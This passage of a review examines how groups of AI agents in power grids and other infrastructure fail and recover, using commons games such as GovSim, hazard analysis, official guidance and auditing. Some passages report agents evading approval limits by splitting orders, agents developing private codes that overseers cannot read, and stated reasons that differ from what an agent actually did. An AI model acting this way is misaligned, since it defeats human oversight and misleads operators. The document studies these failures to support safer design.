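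Letting reputation fade over time also hurts agents that are rarely active. *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (2022) modeled reputation on question-and-answer websites and found that a reputation built on 5 contributions faded to the threshold after a month of inactivity, while one built on 500 or 1,000 took about five months. In a utility, the agent for a backup generator that runs twice a year would be the first to lose its reputation.

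Designs that depend on a central point fare worst. If the roadside unit or the jury's coordinator is out of reach, nobody can block a hostile member. If a central controller must renew permissions at every step, as in the scheme of Nipu and colleagues, every member cut off by an outage loses its permissions, including honest ones. If each member instead keeps its own trust scores and broadcasts updates, the extra traffic can overload a large network. *Trusted Energy-Aware Hierarchical Routing (TEAHR) for Wireless Sensor Networks* describes a simulated network of 1,000 sensors in which such updates delayed the data.

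Rules that require several signatures can differ widely in how often they block legitimate actions. If each signer is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a rule that needs two named signers blocks legitimate actions 19 per cent of the time. Accepting any two of three signers cuts this to 2.8 per cent, and an intruder must still take over two signers. If all three signers depend on one radio mast and lose contact together, the rate rises to 10 per cent.

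Checks that an agent can make on its own still work when its link goes down. A substation agent can verify a signature with a stored key, although it won't learn if the key has been stolen since the link failed. It can also measure the current on its own line and rate neighbours whose conduct it observes directly, as the sensors of Ishmanov and colleagues do.

A silent agent looks the same whether it is honest or hostile, so no rule for handling silence can keep every honest member and exclude every hostile one. A utility can instead decide which actions to allow based on the harm each could do. The controllers at the ends of lines T and P could always be allowed to disconnect their own overheating equipment, since this doesn't require other agents to trust them. They would lose the right to move power onto a neighbour's line when their last confirmed contact was too old. Honest controllers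 would then be unable to help each other until the outage ended, even if moving 15 megawatts would have saved the line.

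## Experiments on recovery after a shock

When the outage on T and P ends, the two controllers can help each other again, but the grid may be in worse condition by then. To study whether groups can restore a damaged system, researchers have mostly used games in which several players share one resource.

### A lake with five fishers

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch. They then see what everyone caught, which lets reputations form, and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover.

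The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. But each agent wants a large catch, and a small excess is enough to ruin the lake. The table shows the stock at the start of each period if every agent tries to take 12. For comparison, it also shows a battery bank that faces the same demand and receives 50 units of solar power each period.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
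| Lake | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery bank | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

In a reservoir or battery bank, as in the lake, everyone draws on one stock, so what one user takes is unavailable to the others later. But rain and sunshine refill the reservoir and battery regardless of how much is left, while new fish come only from the remaining fish. After overuse, the battery's users go without a sixth of their demand from period 6 onwards, and the fishers get nothing from period 4.

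The lake is a better model of a grid restarting after a blackout, because most large power stations need outside electricity to start. The more of the grid is running, the faster the rest can restart.

### Which groups keep the lake alive

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake game and two similar games about pasture and river pollution. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month or two. Overuse rose by about 22 per cent when the agents could not talk. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened survival by four months on average.

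The researchers also added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents that had fished together for three months. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average harvest per agent fell more clearly, from 66 to 35 units. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing game and mixed strong and weak models. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 lasted the year, while groups of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, before they could talk. Every run lasted the year with one copy of GPT-4o-mini among four of DeepSeek-V3. One run in three lasted with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, and none lasted with three or more.

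If the weak member of the group takes 20 tons and the other four agents take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. If all five agents then take only 6 tons each, the lake is full again a month later. DeepSeek-V3 agents did cut their catch when necessary. Four copies of GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake perfectly on their own, but with the same weak partner they lasted less than four months on average.

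The wording of the task also mattered. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to clear, but kept the mathematics the same, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months. The way agents reason can also make a large difference, even without messages. In a version of GovSim described in *Theory of Scene*, agents that worked out who should do what from their roles and the shared situation harvested 400 units, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

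### A score for recovery

Survival time does not show how much a group lost or how much it regained. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a score for *cooperative resilience*, a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its members' joint welfare, and to transform in response to them.

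1. Choose indicators of joint welfare, such as how much of the resource is left and how equally the members share it.
2. Record each indicator over time, with and without the shock.
3. Find the lowest point after the shock. For the fall before it, divide the area under the disturbed curve by the area under the undisturbed one. Call the result F, and calculate G in the same way for the recovery.
4. Combine them as J = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b), where t is the time before the shock, a the length of the fall and b the length of the recovery.
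5. Combine the indicators with a *harmonic mean*, which gives the most influence to the lowest. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.6, while their ordinary average is 0.75.

Suppose a reservoir would stay at 100 without a shock. The shock comes after 10 hours, and the level falls steadily to 60 over the next 5 hours, then rises steadily to 90 over another 10. It averages 80 during the fall and 75 during the rise, so F is 0.8 and G is 0.75. The score is (10 + 4 + 7.5) / 25, or 0.86.

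| Time of the shock | Level returns to 90 | Level stays at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 hours | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| After 100 hours | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The formula treats the time before the shock as perfect performance, so the same damage looks milder if it comes later. It also barely distinguishes a group that regains most of its loss from one that regains nothing. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring robustness and resilience separately, and a utility could likewise look at F and G separately before combining them.

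For repeated shocks, the method multiplies the average of two successive scores by 1 plus the improvement between them. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84. A group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.80, although it did better than the first group on the first shock and equally well on the second. The formula rewards learning, but it would rank a control system that failed badly in its first storm above one that coped with both.

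### People and GPT-4 agents

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used the score to compare people with GPT-4 agents. The players collected apples from six trees. Apples regrew faster on trees with more apples left, and a tree disappeared when someone took its last one. A greedy bot harvested apples throughout.

The researchers added one, two or three shocks, each of which removed every apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Both kinds of group played these nine scenarios in order of increasing difficulty, with and without messages. People sent short voice messages, while the agents wrote messages of up to 50 words and noted lessons after each scenario.

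| Players | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| People | High scores that stayed stable as the shocks grew | Slightly higher |
| GPT-4 agents | Scores fell sharply as the shocks grew | Higher, but still low when shocks were both frequent and large |

People also played a version four times as long in which apples regrew more slowly. Those who could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. The agents did not play this version because they had already emptied the map within 250 steps in the shorter game.

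The researchers measured every group against one baseline, the median of the four groups' typical results. This is fairer than measuring each group against its own undisturbed performance, which could have given a high score to a group that always stripped its trees, since a shock would have left it little worse off. But with a shared baseline, a group that harvests more sensibly without a shock gets a higher resilience score even if it recovers no better, so the scores don't measure recovery alone. The scenarios also always got harder in the same order, so the players' growing experience may have hidden some of the effect of larger shocks. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

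People's advantage also depends on the type of shock and the kind of agent. In the 2024 study, which had no human players, agents trained by trial and error coped better than GPT-4 agents when apples vanished, while GPT-4 agents did better when greedy bots arrived and later left, because they changed how they harvested afterwards.

### Learning what to reward

Developers can use a score that ranks behaviour to decide what to reward during training. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, did this with two agents sharing a tree of 16 apples. They recorded 500 runs in which the agents moved at random and lost some apples halfway through, then ranked the runs by resilience. A program used the ranking to infer a reward that would have given more points to the more resilient runs.

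The best version combined this shared reward with a point for each apple an agent ate. For the shared part, the researchers chose six measurements: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the number of apples around each agent. The shared part encouraged the agents to stay near plentiful apples and discouraged large differences between their distances to the nearest apple. After training, one agent roamed while the other stayed near one edge.

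The researchers tested the pair with three shocks in each run of 5,000 steps: a loss of apples, then slower regrowth, then a period when one agent moved at random. The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of runs, far less often than agents trained only to eat, and they ate more in total. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of agents trained with PPO, a common method that here rewarded each agent for its own apples. It was not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, an established method for cooperative teams.

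A larger test with four agents and three trees gave a similar result.

| Reward | Resilience score | Apples eaten per agent | Runs in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.89 | 22.9 | 6 of 50 |
| Own apples only | 0.81 | 16.7 | 25 of 50 |
| None (random movement) | 0.27 | 14.5 | 50 of 50 |

The difference in resilience between the first two rows is not statistically significant, although one group used up all the apples four times as often as the other. A utility choosing between two controllers should therefore compare how often each one leads to collapse, as well as their resilience scores.

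Several agents trained only on the resilience reward became so cautious that they left apples uneaten and earned little. The equivalent in a water company would be pumps that keep the reservoir full by leaving taps dry. The hybrid reward avoided this problem, but all the tests included shocks, so they do not show how much it would reduce performance in a year without any. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole map and that the researchers know when the shock began. During a real fault, control room operators often lack a full view of the system and do not know when the fault began.

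### When the shortage continues

A drought or a lost power station may last for months, so groups may have to live with less instead of waiting for a recovery. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this with four copies of a model sharing an energy reserve. Each agent ran a household-sized system with its own battery and had to keep its own power on. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to protect the reserve.

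All three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow as fast as they needed. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a day and they needed 11, they emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. To avoid this, each agent would have had to save a little under half a kilowatt-hour a night, about 5 per cent of its demand. More reasoning effort helped Gemini considerably but not the other two.

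No group refilled the reserve after emptying it, but that result depends heavily on the rules. The reserve regrows like the fish in the lake, so once empty it stays empty unless the agents contribute their own power. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a real storage system would also have outside generation, charging limits and network constraints. The early overuse is therefore better evidence about a real battery bank than the failure to recover is.

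In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of agents facing a shortage write their own rules. Five agents shared a lake for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to avoid eventually starving. They could propose rules such as catch limits, payments or the expulsion of a member, written as short programs, and vote on them. The table shows how often the lake lasted and nobody starved, across 40 runs with eight models from 2025 and 2026.

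| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | No rules (%) | Agents' own rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0 | 2.5 |

Even the gain in good times is uncertain, because it is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for testing six differences. On the smallest lake, extended reasoning raised success to 27.5 per cent, but all eleven successful groups expelled members to do so. A starting reserve of 100 units raised success by the same amount, and ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with it kept everyone. That reserve could have covered the final shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game lasted. Most groups still failed, partly because the agents first had to pass a rule for releasing it. A utility could avoid that delay by deciding in advance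 when its agents may release emergency reserves.

Expelling a member resembles cutting off one district to save the rest of a grid. The agents often proposed expulsions but almost never voted for them. In a replay of one expulsion rule, they approved the rule 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Agents choosing which district to cut off during a shortage may therefore reject every option until the whole grid fails. Operators can decide the order of disconnection in advance, as they already do for automatic load shedding.

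### What the games leave out

In the games, taking an apple from one tree doesn't affect the others, but opening one breaker in a power grid changes the flow on many lines. The games therefore test whether agents limit what they take, but not whether they can reconnect a damaged grid in a safe order. The roles are also simpler than in real infrastructure. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to the resource. On a river, the upstream water company can take its share first.

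Most of the games also pause while the agents decide. In a fishing game, a language model can spend a minute choosing its catch because the fish stock does not change until every agent has chosen. An overloaded power line would keep heating during that minute.

The games include permanent losses, such as a dead lake or a vanished tree, but these come from the players' own overuse. In the apple experiments, each removal of apples left at least one on every tree, so the group could always recover. By contrast, a storm can destroy a transformer outright, and a replacement can take months to arrive.

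Real emergencies also combine faults. The apple game with the greedy bot put two stresses on a group at once, but the three shocks in the 2026 test started more than 1,000 steps apart. In all these experiments, agents could either exchange messages throughout a run or not at all. None of the researchers let a group come to rely on talking and then cut the link as the resource collapsed, although a single storm can cut both a grid's communications and its power supply.

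## Hazard analyses, official guidance and audits

In a *hazard analysis*, engineers go through a design and list what each part could do wrong, why, and what would prevent harm. This can reveal a dangerous combination of events before it ever occurs, such as a storm cutting communications and power together. That is useful for AI agents in infrastructure because nobody has yet counted their failures. But the list does not show how often each failure would happen, and it leaves out anything the engineers did not think of.

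### Two agents on a cut-off grid

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits groups of agents because it also covers harm that arises when every component works. For each command a controller can give, the engineer asks whether harm could result from withholding it, giving it, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

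Suppose a storm has cut a town's line to the main grid. The local power stations supply 80 megawatts at full output, and customers want 100. One agent can disconnect customers in blocks of 5 megawatts. Another runs a battery that can supply or absorb up to 20 megawatts and holds enough energy for an hour at full output. Either agent could close the gap alone. If both do, the town has a surplus of 20 megawatts, which could make the power stations shut down automatically.

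Normally the agents would settle this by message, but the storm has also brought down the network. They can still both measure the grid's frequency, which falls in a shortage and rises in a surplus. Engineers could therefore give them these rules:

- The battery supplies 1 megawatt for every 0.02 hertz (cycles per second) below 50, and absorbs 1 megawatt for every 0.02 hertz above. It reaches its full 20 megawatts at 49.6.
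- The load agent disconnects a block when the frequency stays below 49.5 for two seconds. It reconnects a block after five minutes at 50.1 or above.

| Unsafe action | Cause | Safeguard that needs no network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent acts | Each waits for the other's reply | The battery responds to frequency without asking |
| Both agents cover the whole gap | Both receive the same alarm | The battery holds the frequency at 49.6, above the load agent's limit |
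| The load agent disconnects customers too late | A language model takes seconds to answer | A conventional relay applies the rule |
| The load agent reconnects customers while the battery still covers the gap | The shortage looks over | The frequency stays below 50 as long as the battery supplies power |
| The battery recharges while customers have no power | Its instructions reward a full battery | At 5 megawatts of spare power, the frequency reaches 50.1 and the load agent reconnects a block |
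| The battery runs out and stops at once | The load agent has an old report of its charge | The battery reduces its output in steps, and the load agent responds to each drop in frequency |
| The load agent leaves customers off after a power station restarts | Nobody can tell it | The frequency rises, which starts the five-minute count |

The limit of 50.1 matters because at 50.04 the town has only 2 megawatts to spare. If the load agent reconnected a 5-megawatt block then, the battery would have to supply the other 3 megawatts until it was empty, and the load agent would disconnect the same customers again. Testing either agent alone would not reveal this loop.

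The safeguards could themselves cause the load agent to leave customers without power indefinitely. Once the town's line to the main grid is back, the frequency reflects the balance of the whole grid and seldom stays at 50.1 Hz for five minutes. The load agent needs another rule for that situation.

The table also covers only grid frequency. An engineer who considered only frequency would have listed automatic disconnection of customers as a safeguard against the Iberian blackout, but it made the overvoltage worse. The table doesn't show whether a utility should expect the event in a given row once a year or once a century.

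### Six failure modes and four stages of testing

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways that teams of language-model agents inside one organisation can fail. Its examples are invented.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure: others build on one agent's mistake | An agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others order materials and book trucks to match |
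| Communication failure: agents understand a message differently | A grid agent reports a substation as "stable", and a press agent announces that power is back |
| Monoculture collapse: agents built on one model share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's errors | A planning panel adopts one member's preference for social media advertising |
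| Deficient theory of mind: an agent misjudges what others know or will do | One agent orders extra stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices so far that demand collapses |
| Mixed motives: agents' separate targets conflict | One agent splits its orders into amounts of $9,999 to avoid another's $10,000 approval limit |

In the substation example, the grid agent's message meant that the substation was no longer about to fail, though it could not yet carry a full load. Thousands of residents turned on their appliances and caused a second blackout. Neither agent malfunctioned, and the message would have passed any check of its signature or its sender's reputation. A figure such as "can carry 12 megawatts" would have been harder to misread.

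Reid and colleagues distinguish a *failure mode*, the way something goes wrong, from a *risk*, which also includes its probability and the harm it would do. They leave the harm to each organisation to judge. To learn more about the probability, they recommend testing in stages that gradually expose more of the real world:

1. **Simulation:** the agents face simplified problems.
2. **Sandbox:** the agents face realistic constraints but cannot affect anything real.
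3. **Pilot:** the organisation uses the agents on a small scale, with extra controls and supervision.
4. **Full deployment:** staff monitor for known failures and look for new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before going further.

Because simulations leave things out, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the load and battery agents failed in 3 of 1,000 simulated storms, a factor of 10 would give an expected rate of 3 per cent. The choice of factor is a judgement, though, and rare failures may not appear in the simulations at all. After 300 simulated storms without a failure, the true rate in the simulator could still be 1 per cent, which the same factor would raise to 10 per cent. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately introducing faults, for example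 by cutting communications or adding a malfunctioning agent.

A pilot can also hide a fault, because an operator who is watching closely may cancel the second correction every time. The fault will then appear only when the supervision ends. Earlier results may also no longer apply once the agents are changed, since Reid and colleagues regard an agent with reworded instructions or a new tool as effectively a different one.

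Their method assumes that one organisation controls every agent and that all of them are trusted members of its network. It therefore does not cover intruders, or two neighbouring grid companies whose agents interact on the same power line.

### Diagrams of a future grid

Darius and colleagues use diagrams to look for problems between agents. Their notation, Agentology, has separate symbols for people, software that follows fixed rules and software whose behaviour involves chance. Different lines show whether agents exchange messages or affect each other only through their surroundings. In such a diagram, the controllers on T and P would have no message line between them, but a line through the shared grid would connect them. A plan of the communications network alone would not show that connection.

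However, a diagram cannot show whether a loop is stable. Darius and colleagues adopt a classification in which a loop is unstable if its feedback either all reinforces changes or all dampens them. The feedback in the earlier model of over-correction only dampens, so the loop would count as unstable, but whether the group settles depends on the gain, which the diagram does not show.

The same study imagines AI agents at every level of a smart grid, from household appliances to trade between countries, and traces four ways their interaction could go wrong:

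- **Herding:** a favourable forecast prompts trading programs to buy. The price rises, other programs follow the trend, and news of the rise brings in more buyers until the price collapses.
- **Collusion:** rival bidding programs learn to match each other's price increases.
- **Chaotic prices:** programs that follow trends, programs that bet against them and programs that fake them produce one bubble after another.
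- **Private codes:** agents develop a code that people cannot read. An intruder learns it and sends false signals, cooperation breaks down, and the failure spreads through the grid.

The private codes have some experimental basis, since the microgrid controllers in *PowerNet* developed coded messages during training. Intrusion detection usually looks for departures from normal behaviour, and Darius and colleagues point out that these are harder to detect if the code keeps changing.

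Nobody has observed the whole six-step sequence from ordinary cooperation to a blackout. If each step followed from the one before half the time, one case in 64 would end in a blackout, compared with more than half of cases if each step followed nine times in ten. The scenario doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

### Separating a decision from permission to act

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (July 2026), rates nine kinds of agent design. Multi-agent systems rate low for safety, accountability and security. The only design that rates high for safety treats the language model as untrusted and enforces limits outside it, so the part that proposes an action cannot also authorise it. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

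Grid-Agent's power-flow check, the operator approval that Emerson requires and trust-based permissions all apply this principle, but none of them prevents a double correction if each agent has its own check. A supervisor running one shared check could, but Al-Refai and colleagues warn that a supervisor can become a bottleneck and must itself be trusted. In the cut-off town, the agents also couldn't reach the supervisor, because the network would be down.

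They also describe a useful idea from vehicle safety. Engineers define the conditions a system is built to handle, and the system must detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. The load and battery agents would leave theirs when the main line returns.

### What authorities ask for

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which cyber security agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published in December 2025. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment. The principles are voluntary.

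The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. They describe predictive models as typical near the equipment and language models as typical on business networks, perhaps working with exported data. Their main recommendations are:

- Check whether established technology would do the job before choosing AI.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
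- Set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it.
- Train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, and keep up their manual skills.
- Obtain contracts under which operators can switch off AI features in the products they buy.

CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI agents but give no advice about several agents acting on the same equipment. Their most relevant warning is that AI could raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. Two grid companies could follow every recommendation and still overload line P, because neither operator would know what the other had approved.

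The agencies recommend that operators list their AI components and everything that relies on them. If the list also recorded which lines and substations each agent can affect, engineers could find the pairs of agents that need a joint test. Neighbouring companies would have to compare their lists.

The European Union's binding AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027.

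The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. That wording is broad enough to include a neighbouring agent, but it does not require the agents to be tested together. Some agents may also fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A battery agent that balances supply every day might not count as a safety component.

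### What an auditor needs to reconstruct a joint failure

An auditor can check whether a utility followed such rules only if the utility kept records. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, and recording the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. They acknowledge that AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits.

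To explain a failure between agents, an auditor needs logs from each agent, with clocks that agree closely enough to show the order of events. Suppose a power station in the cut-off town trips because of a surplus. The load agent's log shows that it disconnected 20 megawatts at 14:03:06, and the battery's log shows that it began to supply 20 megawatts at 14:03:07. If their clocks may differ by two seconds, the auditor cannot tell which acted first. The battery may have started even though the frequency was already recovering, or the load agent may have acted even though the battery had already covered the gap, and these faults have different remedies.

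The auditor would need synchronised clocks, the readings each agent acted on, every message between them, and the versions of the models and their instructions. The utility also has to keep a language model's original output, since rerunning the model may not reproduce it. Asking the agent to explain its action is a poor substitute. Reid and colleagues point out that a stated reason may not reflect the computation that led to the action.

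Even conventional equipment does not always leave enough evidence, as the missing fault records from the Iberian blackout showed. Near misses are worth recording too. If the load and battery agents logged each time both began to correct the same shortage and one stopped in time, engineers could start to estimate how often the hazard in the second row of the table occurs.
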